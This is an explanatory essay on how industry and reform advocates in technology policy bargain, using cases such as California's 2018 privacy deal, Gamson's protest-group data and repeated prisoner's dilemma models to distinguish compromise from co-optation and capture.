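# Trust, compromise and co-optation between industry and reform advocates in technology policy

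## What separates a compromise with an opponent from being co-opted?

Much technology policy comes out of bargaining between industry advocates, who represent companies or trade associations, and reform advocates, who represent groups seeking tighter rules on those industries. They oppose each other over data privacy, children's safety online and, in recent years, frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Many also form personal ties, such as friendships, years at the same employer or regular confidential calls. These ties may help opponents reach agreements, or they may lead the reformers to stop pressing for tighter rules.

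Two episodes from California illustrate the difference. In 2018 Californians for Consumer Privacy, a group that the property developer Alastair Mactaggart led and largely paid for, had gathered enough signatures to put a privacy law on the November ballot. Technology companies disliked the measure, and legislators find it much harder to amend a law that voters have passed directly. In June the legislature passed the California Consumer Privacy Act instead, and Mactaggart withdrew the measure. In exchange for the statute, his group gave up a provision that would have let consumers sue over a wide range of violations. The Act let them sue only over certain data breaches.

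The other episode dates from 1934, when a doctor named Francis Townsend began organising elderly Americans to support a plan to pay 200 dollars a month to everyone aged sixty or over who did not work and who spent the money within the month. The Townsend Movement had about a million members at its peak, and politicians courted it. Amenta and Young (1999), in *How Social Movements Matter*, describe how the movement opposed Upton Sinclair's campaign for governor of California because he would not endorse the Townsend Plan, although he proposed pensions of 50 dollars a month. His opponent, the conservative Republican Frank Merriam, endorsed the plan, knowing that this did not commit him to anything. The movement also sought "memorials", formal requests from the state legislature asking Congress to adopt the plan, but these did little for the elderly in California, and no state ever passed a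 Townsend Plan.

### Why the same people keep meeting

Most American state legislatures meet every year, and a technology bill that dies in one session often comes back in the next, before the same committee and with the same lobbyists. Standards bodies work on a single document for years. The hiring pool is also small, and legislative offices, regulators, company policy teams and advocacy groups recruit from one another, so an advocate may negotiate with a former colleague.

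Industry and reform advocates often bargain over bill text, such as a definition, a size threshold, or who may sue. In states that allow ballot measures, a reform group can threaten to go to the voters, and because such a campaign is expensive for everyone, the threat alone can start a negotiation. The two sides also bargain over technical standards, because regulators and courts may treat compliance with them as compliance with the law. In Washington, the bargaining is often about federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same matter. Industry advocates tend to want one national rule, while reform advocates fear losing stronger state rules.

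Much of the research on how such bargains turn out concerns protest movements. Burstein, writing in the same volume as Amenta and Young, finds no theoretical reason to separate social movement organisations from interest groups, since both try to influence public policy and both face elected officials who care above all about re-election. That seems right for what a group wins, but less obviously right for personal ties, because members of a mass movement don't socialise with their opponents.

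### Trust, compromise and the outside option

Trust between opponents is a willingness to rely on the other side's word when being wrong would be damaging. In *The Role of Trust in Policymaking*, Cairney and Wellstead collect definitions of trust from across the social sciences. Mayer and colleagues, writing in 1995, centre theirs on a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. The political theorist Russell Hardin grounds trust in self-interest, so that you trust someone if you believe she will be reliable because she wants to keep her relationship with you. Neither definition requires the parties to like each other. Cairney and Wellstead say that repeated interaction and face-to-face contact help trust grow, and they suggest that the threat of enforcement is better understood as a substitute for trust. The California privacy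 deal needed fairly little trust because the governor signed the Act on the last day Mactaggart could withdraw his measure, so neither side had to rely on the other's promise for long.

A compromise is a deal that leaves each side better off, by its own goals, than having no deal. Whether a deal meets that definition depends on each side's outside option, which is what that side can expect to get if the talks fail. For a reform group, the outside option is what a continued campaign would probably have delivered, allowing for the chance of defeat, so it is less than the group's full list of demands but more than nothing.

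A group is co-opted when it accepts recognition, access or money and eases its pressure without winning matching policy gains. Co-optation differs from capture, in which a regulator or watchdog comes to serve the interests of the industry it should check. A co-opted campaign group may do nothing for the industry except go quiet.

### Selznick and the Tennessee Valley Authority

*TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), by the sociologist Philip Selznick, established co-optation as a concept in social science, and organisation theorists still build on it, as *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) does. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency, in 1933 to build dams, sell electricity and improve farming across a poor region of the South. Its leaders said they would work through local institutions. Selznick studied what this meant in practice and described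 co-optation as a defensive move in which an organisation brings outsiders into its leadership or policy-making to avert threats to its stability or survival.

Selznick distinguished formal from informal co-optation. In formal co-optation, an organisation gives outsiders visible positions and some of the administrative work but keeps control of the decisions. The TVA did this with local farmers' associations, which lent the agency legitimacy and helped run its programmes but did not set its policy.

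Informal co-optation worked in almost the opposite way. The TVA needed peace with the most powerful agricultural interests in the valley, so it gave control of its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges, whose advisers worked closely with the American Farm Bureau Federation, which better-off farmers dominated. By Selznick's account, these partners got real influence with little public acknowledgement, and the agency changed as a result. It retreated from its policy of keeping a protective strip of public land around its reservoirs and sided against other New Deal agencies that the Farm Bureau disliked.

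Only the formal version, in which outsiders received seats without power, matches co-optation as defined above. The informal version, in which they received power with little formal representation, is closer to capture. A reform advocate who joins an advisory board could be in either position, and the invitation alone doesn't show which. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the TVA's creation and early years, treats conflict and domination as central.

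### Gamson's 53 protest groups

Selznick studied one agency, whereas William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) covers 53 American groups that challenged an established power between 1800 and 1945. It scores each group on two outcomes. The first is acceptance, which depends on whether opponents came to treat the group as "a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests" (Gamson, quoted in Giugni 1994, *The outcomes of social movements*). The second is new advantages, which depends on whether the people the group claimed to speak for gained anything during the challenge or its aftermath. Since a group could achieve both, either or neither, there are four possible results.

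| | Won new advantages | Won few or none |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents recognised the group | Full response: 20 groups | Co-optation: 5 groups |
| Opponents did not recognise the group | Gains without recognition: 6 groups | Collapse: 22 groups |

The left-hand column adds up to 26 groups, the 49 per cent that Fuller (2005), in *What Works?*, reports as having won most or all of the advantages they sought. (Gamson called gains without recognition "preemption", a use of the word that has nothing to do with federal law.)

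Co-optation, in which a group wins recognition but no gains, was the rarest result. Of the 25 groups that won recognition, 20 also won gains, compared with only 6 of the 28 that went unrecognized. I think it would be too quick to treat this as a strong argument for reformers to take a seat at the table, for reasons the study's critics give.

Strong groups may win both recognition and gains because they are strong, in which case the recognition did not cause the gains. Giugni also reports complaints about the large share of trade unions in the sample. An employer who recognises a union has usually agreed to bargain over wages as well, so unions tend to win recognition and gains together. A privacy group can get a seat on an advisory committee without winning any gains. The sociologist Jack Goldstone reanalysed the data in 1980 and found that a group's organisation and tactics had no effect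 on its success, and he pointed to national crises instead.

Scholars still disagree about whether access to elites helps movements. Amenta and Young cite Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward's view that such access can blunt a movement's impact. Fishman and Everson argue that conversation, as well as disruption, can win major concessions.

Gamson's grid cannot distinguish compromise from co-optation because it does not record whether a recognised group stopped pushing, or what the group could have gained by refusing to compromise. Some recognised groups may have fought on and lost. Gamson also measured gains against each group's own programme, and Amenta and Young object that this overstates the success of a group that asks for little and gets it.

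### A test for deals

Both gaps suggest judging a deal by comparing what the group got with what it could have got without the deal at the time, and by whether the group can still oppose the industry afterwards.

A little arithmetic makes the comparison clearer. Let *V* be the value to the group of outright victory, *p* the chance of it, *L* the harm if the campaign fails and leaves matters worse, and *c* the cost of fighting on. The outside option is then

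$$O = pV - (1-p)L - c$$

Suppose a group values a strong law at 100 and the compromise on offer at 40. If failure does no harm and campaigning costs nothing, the group should take the compromise whenever it puts its chance of victory below 40 per cent. If failure does a harm of 10 and campaigning costs 5, the break-even chance rises to 50 per cent. Burstein warns that campaigns can do this kind of harm, because drawing public attention to an issue moves policy further from what the group wants if the public sides against the group.

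The freedom to oppose matters because gains can shrink after a law is signed. Piven and Cloward argue, as summarised in *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni, 1998), that governments usually withdraw concessions once turmoil subsides. Burstein expects organised interests to have most influence over how agencies and courts apply a law when the public is paying little attention and the law leaves officials wide discretion. A reform group that has come to depend on industry money, promised not to campaign, or let its membership drift away can do little about either. Mactaggart's group kept its freedom, and in 2020 it took a second privacy measure to the voters, who passed it.

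The charge of co-optation fits when a group accepts less than it could have expected without a deal and also eases its opposition. A group that accepts a poor deal but can still fight has made a mistake, which it may be able to repair in the next legislative session. Giving up the fight in return for good terms is a compromise, though a fragile one.

By this standard the Townsend Movement's dealings with Merriam were a bad bargain, since an endorsement provided no pensions and Sinclair was at least offering some. But the movement remained active, and its membership peaked two years later, in 1936. In 1935 Congress had passed the Social Security Act, which created federal old-age insurance and helped states to pay pensions to the elderly poor. *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, a teaching chapter, credits the movement with influencing the Act. Amenta and Young are more careful. They rank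 the Townsendites among the most influential challengers in American history if they were responsible for those benefits, but that responsibility has to be established.

### Why nobody observes the outside option

To establish it, a researcher must work out what would have happened without the movement. This is hard even in simple cases. In 1995 Greenpeace called for a boycott of Shell over the company's plan to dispose of the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation in the North Sea. Sales fell, and Shell dropped the plan within weeks. Giugni points out that one still cannot rule out that a third party, such as a senior politician, intervened. The timing of events sometimes helps. According to the same teaching chapter, three-quarters of the rise in Black voter turnout in the American South during the civil rights movement came before the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act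 of 1965, so those laws cannot explain most of it.

Deals are even harder to judge, because a deal cancels the campaign that would have shown whether the advocates could win. Californians never voted on the 2018 privacy measure, so nobody knows whether it would have passed. The people with the best information also have reasons to slant it. An advocate who signed will tend to remember the campaign's chances as poor, while a rival who stayed out will tend to remember them as good. A negotiator who has grown fond of the other side may misjudge those chances without noticing.

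Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that claims of capture often rest on little more than a plausible story. Their example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the federal commission supervising the railroads satisfied popular demand while its supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Writers have since quoted the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only what one interested observer predicted. A friendly email between an industry advocate and a reform advocate deserves the same caution as evidence of co-optation.

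Better evidence usually exists, though it is fragmentary, such as polls from before the deal, signature counts, committee votes, and the fate of similar groups that refused similar offers. This evidence gives a range for the outside option. In the example above, if that range is 10 to 30, a compromise worth 40 was a good deal. If the range is 25 to 60, honest people will disagree about whether the group sold out, and more documents about social contact between the two sides will not settle the disagreement.

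## When can opponents who will meet again keep a bargain?

Mactaggart could trade his ballot measure for a signed law on a single day, but in most bargains between opponents, one side acts first and then waits. A reform advocate might drop a demand in March and learn only in August whether the industry advocate kept the companies she represents from reopening the bill. No court will enforce such an understanding, and often neither side has put it in writing. The prospect of dealing with each other again can still give both sides a reason to keep it. Game theorists have worked out how much cooperation that prospect can support, which depends on a few quantities that people in politics can at least roughly estimate.

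### Two lobbyists and a private understanding

Suppose two lobbyists strike a bargain at the start of a legislative session. The industry advocate promises that her companies will not slip late amendments into a bill, and the reform advocate promises that his group will not attack those companies in the press while the committee works. Later, each must decide whether to keep the promise without knowing what the other has decided. The table shows what each side gains, measured by its own goals, with the industry advocate's number first.

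| | Reform advocate honours | Reform advocate breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Industry advocate honours | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Industry advocate breaks | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the reform advocate keeps his promise, the industry advocate gets 5 by breaking hers and 3 by keeping it. If he breaks his, she gets 1 by breaking hers and 0 by keeping it. Either way she does better by breaking her promise, and the same is true for him. Both therefore break their promises and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 by keeping them.

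This is the prisoner's dilemma. By convention, *T* (here 5) is the temptation to cheat a partner who keeps the bargain, *R* (3) is the reward when both keep it, *P* (1) is the punishment when both cheat, and *S* (0) is the "sucker's payoff" for keeping it when the partner cheats. The game is a dilemma whenever *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. Theorists usually add that 2*R* must exceed *T* + *S*, so that players do better by always keeping the bargain than by taking turns cheating each other.

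### How much future a promise needs

The two now play the same game every session, and each remembers what the other did. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a player cares about later sessions. *Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite 1991), an analysis of bargaining between regulators and firms, uses John Scholz's definition of δ: the ordinary discount for delay multiplied by the perceived chance of another round. An advocate who values next year's results at 95 per cent of this year's and sees an 80 per cent chance of facing the same person again has a δ of 0.76.

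The harshest threat available is to honour the understanding until the other side breaks it once, and then never to cooperate again. An advocate who keeps faith against this threat gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1−δ) in total. One who cheats gets 5 now and 1 in every later round. Keeping faith is at least as good when

$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \ge T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P} = \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5$$

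Below 0.5 no threat can make the promise hold, because a milder one would deter even less.

Tit-for-tat is a milder rule: honour the promise in the first round, then copy whatever the other side did last. A cheat can exploit its forgiveness by breaking in one round, keeping faith in the next while the partner retaliates, and then breaking again, which gives 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Comparing two rounds of this with two rounds of honesty gives *T* + δ*S* ≤ *R* + δ*R*, and so a further condition:

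$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{R-S} = \frac{5-3}{3-0} \approx 0.67$$

Ayres and Braithwaite credit both conditions to the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who in 1980 invited game theorists to submit computer programs to play the repeated game against one another. The first tournament had fourteen entries. The second had 62, and tit-for-tat won. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) used the First World War to show that such cooperation doesn't require friendship. Soldiers in opposing trenches often held their fire for as long as the other side did.

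Two features of the tournaments limit what advocates can learn from them. In the second tournament, the chance of another round was 0.99654, so games averaged about 290 rounds, far more dealings than two lobbyists will have. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, traced the success of cooperation in Axelrod's evolutionary simulation to its limited set of strategies, which left no stable outcome in which everybody defects. When he added the missing strategies to a game of fixed length, cooperation flourished for a while and then died out.

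### When one round matters more than the rest

The sums so far assume that every session matters equally. Politics is lumpier than that, with years of minor bills and then one that sets the rules for a decade. Suppose that both advocates know this session's stakes are *k* times the usual ones and that later sessions will be normal. Cheating now gains *k*(*T*−*R*). It costs the cheat *R*−*P* in every later round, and those losses, weighted by δ, δ², δ³ and so on, add up to δ/(1−δ) times (*R*−*P*). The understanding survives only if

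$$k(T-R) \le \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}(R-P)$$

With the payoffs above, *T*−*R* and *R*−*P* are both 2, so *k* can be at most δ/(1−δ). At δ = 0.9, cooperation can hold in a round worth up to nine times the usual stakes. At δ = 0.6, which is high enough to sustain ordinary promises, the limit is only one and a half times the usual stakes. So two advocates who have kept every small promise for years may still have no good reason to trust each other over the big bill.

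A landmark law usually also leaves few later rounds in which to punish cheating, because it may settle the question for years or override the state laws over which the two sides used to bargain. If δ is normally 0.9 but the law leaves only a 30 per cent chance that the two sides keep dealing with each other, the largest gain from cheating that the relationship can deter falls from 9 to 2.7. A once-in-a-decade law therefore raises the gain from cheating and reduces the penalty, which makes it the hardest bargain to keep.

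The logic comes from the economics of price-fixing. Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, study firms that tacitly hold prices high. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market for a while, and in a boom that market is bigger. The penalty is the loss of future profits, which depends on average demand in later years and so does not grow with the boom. Rotemberg and Saloner conclude that the firms will keep the arrangement going by settling on a lower price when demand is high, so that no firm gains enough from cheating. They cite the railroads in the 1880s, the car industry in the 1950s and cement prices as evidence. The evidence since then is mixed. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a later study of American manufacturing, found little sign of price wars in booms or recessions, though prices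 in high-margin industries did move against the cycle more than others, as the theory implies.

In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, booms come at random, so a boom doesn't worsen what rivals can expect afterwards. A landmark law may leave less to bargain over later, which probably makes political bargains more fragile. Their remedy of promising less when the stakes are high still applies. At δ = 0.9, two advocates facing a bill with twelve times the usual stakes cannot sustain a promise that covers all of it, but they could sustain one that covers three-quarters of it, if the temptation to break the promise shrinks in proportion. They might leave the most valuable clause to an open fight and keep their word on the rest. They can also split the bill into stages, or include an expiry date that forces everyone to negotiate again, which restores some of the later rounds of bargaining.

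### Many stable arrangements, including bad ones

Patience makes honest dealing possible but not certain. Two advocates who always cheat each other are also in a stable position, because neither gains by being the only one to keep the bargain. Many outcomes between these extremes are stable too. This general result is called the folk theorem because, according to Ayres and Braithwaite, nobody remembers who deserves the credit for it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, prove a strong version. In a two-player game, any feasible outcome that gives each player more than he could guarantee himself against a hostile opponent can be stable, provided that both are patient enough. In the lobbyists' game that guarantee is 1, because a player who always breaks the bargain never gets less.

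Some of these stable arrangements are lopsided. Suppose the reform advocate keeps his word every session, while the industry advocate keeps hers in one session and breaks it in the next. She averages 4 and he averages 1.5. If both know that any departure from this pattern ends all cooperation for good, neither will depart from it when δ is above about 0.84. He puts up with being cheated half the time because 1.5 is better than the 1 he would get if cooperation ended. To outsiders the relationship would look cordial and durable, and he could honestly say that his group did better by staying than it would have by walking out.

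A better outside option protects the reformer from a lopsided bargain but makes him a less dependable partner in a fair one. If a credible ballot measure raised what he could get after a rupture from 1 to 2, he would reject the lopsided arrangement, which gives him an average of 1.5. He would also lose less if cooperation ended, so by the first formula he would need a δ of 0.67 rather than 0.5 to keep his promises in the fair arrangement.

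### What people do in the laboratory

Experiments suggest that players do not always reach the best arrangement available, although theorists often assume they will, and Ayres and Braithwaite do so explicitly. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people made 157,170 choices in prisoner's dilemmas. In the repeated versions, the experimenter told the players the chance of another round, which serves as δ, and a random draw after each round decided whether the game continued. Everyone played several such games with different partners, so they had time to learn.

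A longer expected future increased cooperation, but mostly among experienced players. For one set of payoffs, the survey's estimates of cooperation in the opening round of the first game rise only from 49 per cent when δ is about 0.1 to 62 per cent when it is about 0.9. By the fifteenth game, they rise from 20 to 81 per cent over the same range. With the two lobbyists' payoffs, the same regression gives estimates of about 14 per cent at δ = 0.1, 43 per cent at 0.5 and 75 per cent at 0.9.

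Passing the theoretical threshold did not ensure cooperation. By the fifteenth game, 53 per cent of players cooperated at the outset where the payoffs and δ made cooperation stable, against 17 per cent where they did not. The other 47 per cent passed up an arrangement that could have earned both partners more. The main reason seems to be doubt about the partner, and how much doubt a player can have and still gain by cooperating depends on δ. Suppose the reform advocate thinks that the industry advocate will either keep the bargain until he breaks it or cheat from the start. At δ = 0.6 he should keep his own word only if he puts the chance that she is honest at 50 per cent or more. At δ = 0.9 a 6 per cent chance is enough, because the loss from being cheated once is small compared with the gains from a long run of honest dealing. Where the required chance was 50 per cent or lower, 63 per cent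 of experienced players cooperated, compared with 20 per cent elsewhere. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high rates of cooperation only where it was worthwhile despite a great deal of doubt.

Players were also 12 percentage points more likely to open by cooperating with a new partner if their previous partner had done so. Most players used one of three rules: always cheat, tit-for-tat, or cooperate until the first breach and never again.

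Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust effect of altruism, patience, risk aversion or gender in games where self-interest could sustain cooperation. In one of the studies they cover, people who gave more money to a stranger also cooperated more in the repeated game, but only when the expected future was too short for self-interest to sustain it. When asked about their motives, most players in that study said they wanted to earn the most points in the long run. These results suggest that a warm relationship between two lobbyists matters least when they expect many more dealings, and most in a final round or one with unusually high stakes, where either could gain by cheating. But the players knew the payoffs and the value of δ exactly, and lobbyists know neither.

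### When nobody can be sure who cheated

The discussion so far has assumed that each advocate can see what the other did. In a legislature this is usually less clear. A hostile amendment appears the night before a vote, and the reform advocate cannot tell whether his counterpart arranged it, failed to stop it or had never heard of it. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analyse the same problem in a cartel. Each firm sees only the market price, and a low price may mean either that a member has secretly expanded its output or that demand is weak. If the others excused every low price, a member could cheat without being punished. So the cartel has to respond to low prices with a period of competition, even when its members believe that nobody has cheated.

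The two advocates face the same choice. Suppose δ is 0.9, a breach always produces a suspicious event, and such an event also occurs by accident in one of every ten sessions in which both sides keep the bargain. If the first suspicious event ends cooperation permanently, each side can expect an average of 2.05 per session rather than 3, because an accident eventually ends the relationship. If it suspends cooperation for two sessions, the average is 2.71, and neither side gains by cheating. A one-session suspension would be too short to deter cheating. Keeping a partner honest requires some retaliation even when she is probably innocent, but the retaliation should end.

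People in experiments seem to become more forgiving when they might misread each other's moves. Dal Bó and Fréchette compared games in which players saw each other's moves exactly with games in which chance sometimes garbled them. Complex strategies that overlook a bad sign or forgive after a while rose from about 15 to 51 per cent of those in use. Cooperation also depended on how accurate the information was. In one experiment they describe, each player received a private signal of what the partner had done. In the opening round, 78 per cent cooperated when the signal was right nine times in ten, but only 44 per cent did when it was right six times in ten, about as many as one would expect among strangers who meet once.

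Ayres and Braithwaite describe an arrangement of this kind from the early 1980s. The Standards Association of Australia wrote product standards in hundreds of committees, and the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations could send people to only about 50 of them at a time. It relied on the association to say when a standard in another committee raised safety questions. One of the two, who had been responsible for placing the consumer representatives, attributes this trust to the association's fear of exposure rather than to goodwill. If the association had kept quiet, the federation would probably have found out later and caused it political trouble. The federation also asked for drafts and minutes from committees it did not join, which made it riskier for the association to withhold information. The association could be fairly sure that its lapses would come to light, and this mattered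 more than how often the two sides met.

### When the last round is in sight

Some relationships have a known end, because a legislator reaches a term limit or a lobbyist has announced her retirement. Simple theory predicts that both sides will cheat from the start. In the last round, they have no future cooperation to protect, so both cheat. Because both expect this, good behavior in the round before can't affect the last one, so they cheat then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A landmark law with a known date can also weaken cooperation, since advocates who expect betrayal over it have less reason to behave well in the sessions leading up to it.

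Experiments didn't fit this prediction, and *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) offered an explanation. Suppose the reform advocate thinks there is a small chance that the industry advocate always plays tit-for-tat. A calculating industry advocate then has a reason to act as if she does. Her first unprovoked breach would show that she was calculating, and both would cheat from then on. So she cooperates until near the end, and he does too because he gains from cooperation while it lasts. Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which either player cheats stays below a fixed limit, however long the game is.

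That limit is little comfort to lobbyists, because with the payoffs used here and a 10 per cent chance that the other side is a tit-for-tat player, the proof guarantees honest dealing only while more than about 60 rounds remain. But Kreps and colleagues say that their bounds are loose, and *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a laboratory test of their model by Andreoni and Miller, found that it predicted behaviour well. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* also contains a proof that cooperation becomes possible once the number of rounds is not quite common knowledge, meaning that the players are not sure what the others know about it. A lobbyist who tells everyone that this is her last session therefore weakens every promise she makes during it, which she could avoid by keeping her plans vague.

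### When others hear of the breach

Opponents can keep bargains that they could not keep alone if news of a breach spreads through their profession. An industry advocate who cheats one reform group may have to deal with four more, and with committee staff who talk to all of them. If three other counterparts of similar value hear of the breach and stop cooperating with her, she loses four relationships rather than one. At δ = 0.6, that raises the largest round she would honour from 1.5 to 6 times the usual stakes.

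Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, and everyone updates the labels by the same rules. He also showed that cooperation can survive among anonymous members who see only their own dealings, if anyone who meets a cheat starts cheating others, so that one breach eventually ends cooperation across the whole community. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, associate the threat of exclusion with small groups, where people can see how others behave, and this kind of contagion with large ones. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, is sceptical about contagion. He argues that if there is even a small chance that some members behave irrationally, a community needs penalties aimed at particular people, which require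 extensive information and communication.

The experiments support his view. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that in groups of six and of fourteen whose members met at random and anonymously, cooperation fell to the level of strangers who meet once. In groups of four whose members could see who had done what, people did punish on behalf of others, but they reacted more strongly when they had been wronged themselves. In the second round, 89 per cent cooperated with a new partner who had behaved well towards someone else in the first, and 62 per cent with one who had not. When the partner was the same person as before, the figures were 96 and 40 per cent.

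Because many understandings are private, broken promises may go unreported. To complain that an industry advocate broke her promise, a reform advocate has to admit that she made it to him privately, and perhaps that he gave something up for it without telling his allies. He may prefer to say nothing, in which case nobody else learns to be careful. Wolitzky describes a related problem on eBay, where buyers hesitated to leave bad ratings because sellers rated them badly in return. In 2008 the company stopped letting sellers do so. He also discusses traders who escape a bad record by rejoining a platform under a new name. A company can do something similar by replacing its lobbyist or working through a new trade association, and then the reputation that suffers belongs to somebody who has left. Reform advocates can make that escape harder by keeping track of companies as well as individuals.

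### What the two-person game leaves out

The advocates in the model control whether their promises are kept, but real advocates speak for organisations. A chief executive can overrule a company's lobbyist, and a trade association's largest member can act on its own, so a promise can be broken even though the person who made it acted in good faith. A reform advocate may need his members' approval before he can deliver anything. The interests of advocate and organisation can also diverge. A lobbyist takes her working relationships with her to her next job, so she may keep a bargain that her employer would do better to break. A reform advocate may do the same, especially if he has come to care how his counterpart fares.

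Staff turnover makes it less likely that the same two people will meet again. If each side's advocate has a 15 per cent chance of leaving in any year, the chance that both are still there next year is about 72 per cent. With a 5 per cent discount for delay, δ comes to 0.69, barely above what tit-for-tat requires, and the pair can sustain cooperation only in rounds with stakes up to about 2.2 times the usual level. Rotemberg and Saloner acknowledge that endless punishment is not a compelling assumption when the members of an industry change. Organisations can offset some of the effect of turnover by keeping records and introducing successors, and a person who moves to another job in the same small field keeps her reputation and many of her counterparts.

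But turnover can be useful, and agencies sometimes rotate their inspectors to prevent corruption. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that this also prevents cooperation, because the conditions that favour corruption often favour cooperation too. They propose letting a public interest group into the dealings between regulator and firm as a third party with powers of its own. They present the case as purely theoretical and ask others to find out where it holds. A campaign group that changes its negotiators every year would face the same trade-off, since its negotiators would rarely get too close to the other side but the group could rarely rely on a promise.

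The model also leaves out audiences. According to an essay on History News Network, Axelrod used the United States Senate as one of his cases. Senators are tempted to impress their constituents at their colleagues' expense, but over many years of working together they had developed a norm of returning one another's help. The essay contrasts this with a Congress that plays to television viewers, who care little about such courtesies. Similarly, a reform group's donors may reward a public break with the industry, which makes ending cooperation less harmful to the group, and an industry advocate's board may welcome a win over the activists. Both reactions make cheating more attractive. Confidential talks keep those audiences out, but they also exclude other groups that might have punished a breach.

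## When does closeness to the other side become co-optation?

The two lobbyists in the repeated game wanted only the best result for their own side. People who deal with each other for years usually come to care at least a little about how the other fares. That makes a bargain easier to keep, but caring a lot can leave a reform advocate unwilling to fight when he should.

Regulators and firms face the same difficulty. *Tripartism* noted that the conditions that favour cooperation between them often favour corruption and capture too. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the book that followed, Ayres and Braithwaite illustrate this with a survey of 96 Australian regulatory agencies by Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky. Agencies were less likely to prosecute when they oversaw few companies, when those companies belonged to a single industry, when the same inspectors kept visiting the same firms,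 and when many inspectors had worked in the industry. Game theory predicts cooperation under such conditions because both sides expect to meet again. Critics of cosy regulation would expect capture under much the same conditions, and the survey could not show whether agencies prosecuted less because of cooperation or capture.

Repeated contact also helps people who want to break the law together. An official who sees the same firm every year can collect a bribe every year, and both have time to learn whether the other will keep quiet. The two scholars therefore write that anyone looking for corrupt police should start with the squads that deal with gambling, prostitution and drugs, where officers meet the same offenders for years.

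### How much sympathy is too much

Ayres and Braithwaite build their model of capture on an example by the political scientist John Scholz, in which an agency wants a firm to emit less sulphur. If the agency overlooks technical breaches and the firm looks for the best way to clean up, the firm removes 100 tons a year at a cost of $2 million. If the agency enforces every rule strictly and the firm does only what the rules require, the firm removes 75 tons at a cost of $3 million. Each side could do even better by exploiting the other's good faith, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

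They then let lobbying change what the officials want. A captured official gives the firm's results a weight of α, between 0 and 1, and gives the agency's own results the remaining weight:

$$V' = (1-\alpha)\,V_{\text{own}} + \alpha\,V_{\text{opponent}}$$

At α = 0 only the agency's mission counts, and at α = 1 the official wants exactly what the firm wants.

Ayres and Braithwaite modelled a regulator enforcing an existing law. They also gave each public interest group its own α, but only as a fellow enforcer. Extending the model to a reform advocate who bargains with an industry advocate over a bill seems reasonable, since the reform advocate also has a mission and may come to like his counterpart, but their evidence does not cover this case.

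Suppose, then, that the reform advocate has some sympathy for his counterpart. Sympathy does not change how he values mutual honesty (*R*) or mutual cheating (*P*), because both sides get the same. It matters when one side cheats the other. If he cheats an honest opponent, his side gets *T* and hers gets *S*, and he no longer wants to do it once

$$(1-\alpha)T + \alpha S \le R, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \alpha \ge \frac{T-R}{T-S}$$

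If she cheats and he keeps his word anyway, his side gets *S* and hers gets *T*. Retaliating would give both sides *P*. He no longer wants to retaliate once

$$(1-\alpha)S + \alpha T \ge P, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \alpha \ge \frac{P-S}{T-S}$$

Take a game in which *T* = 5, *R* = 4, *P* = 2 and *S* = 0. The reform advocate is tempted to cheat only when α is below 0.2, and he is willing to retaliate only when α is below 0.4. Between those values he is about the best partner an honest industry advocate could want, because he would keep his word even in a final session but would still go to the press if she broke hers. Above 0.4 he would keep his word even if she broke hers. Once she realises this, she can cheat in every session, and his group will have eased its pressure and won nothing for it, which is co-optation.

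With the payoffs that the two lobbyists faced earlier (5, 3, 1 and 0), the order reverses. He stops wanting to retaliate when his sympathy reaches 0.2, but he is tempted to cheat an honest opponent until it reaches 0.4, so no level of sympathy makes him both trustworthy and willing to fight.

| α | Value to him of cheating an honest opponent | Value to him of keeping faith with a cheat | Payoffs 5, 4, 2, 0 | Payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 |
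|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.5 | Tempted to cheat; retaliates | Tempted to cheat; retaliates |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | Honest; retaliates | Tempted to cheat; does not retaliate |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Honest; does not retaliate | Honest; does not retaliate |

A safe range exists only if *T* − *R* is smaller than *P* − *S*, meaning a reform advocate must lose more by letting cheating go unanswered than he would gain by cheating an honest opponent. In Scholz's pollution example the two differences are equal, so both thresholds are the same, at one third if the agency values 25 tons of sulphur at a million dollars.

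The payoff a group can influence most directly is *P*, what it gets from open conflict. A group with a strong outside option has a high *P* and can grow closer to the other side before it stops retaliating. If a credible ballot measure raised *P* from 1 to 2 in the lobbyists' game, the reform advocate would keep retaliating until α reached 0.4 instead of 0.2. Personal closeness is therefore most dangerous for groups with the weakest outside options, which may also be the most grateful for access.

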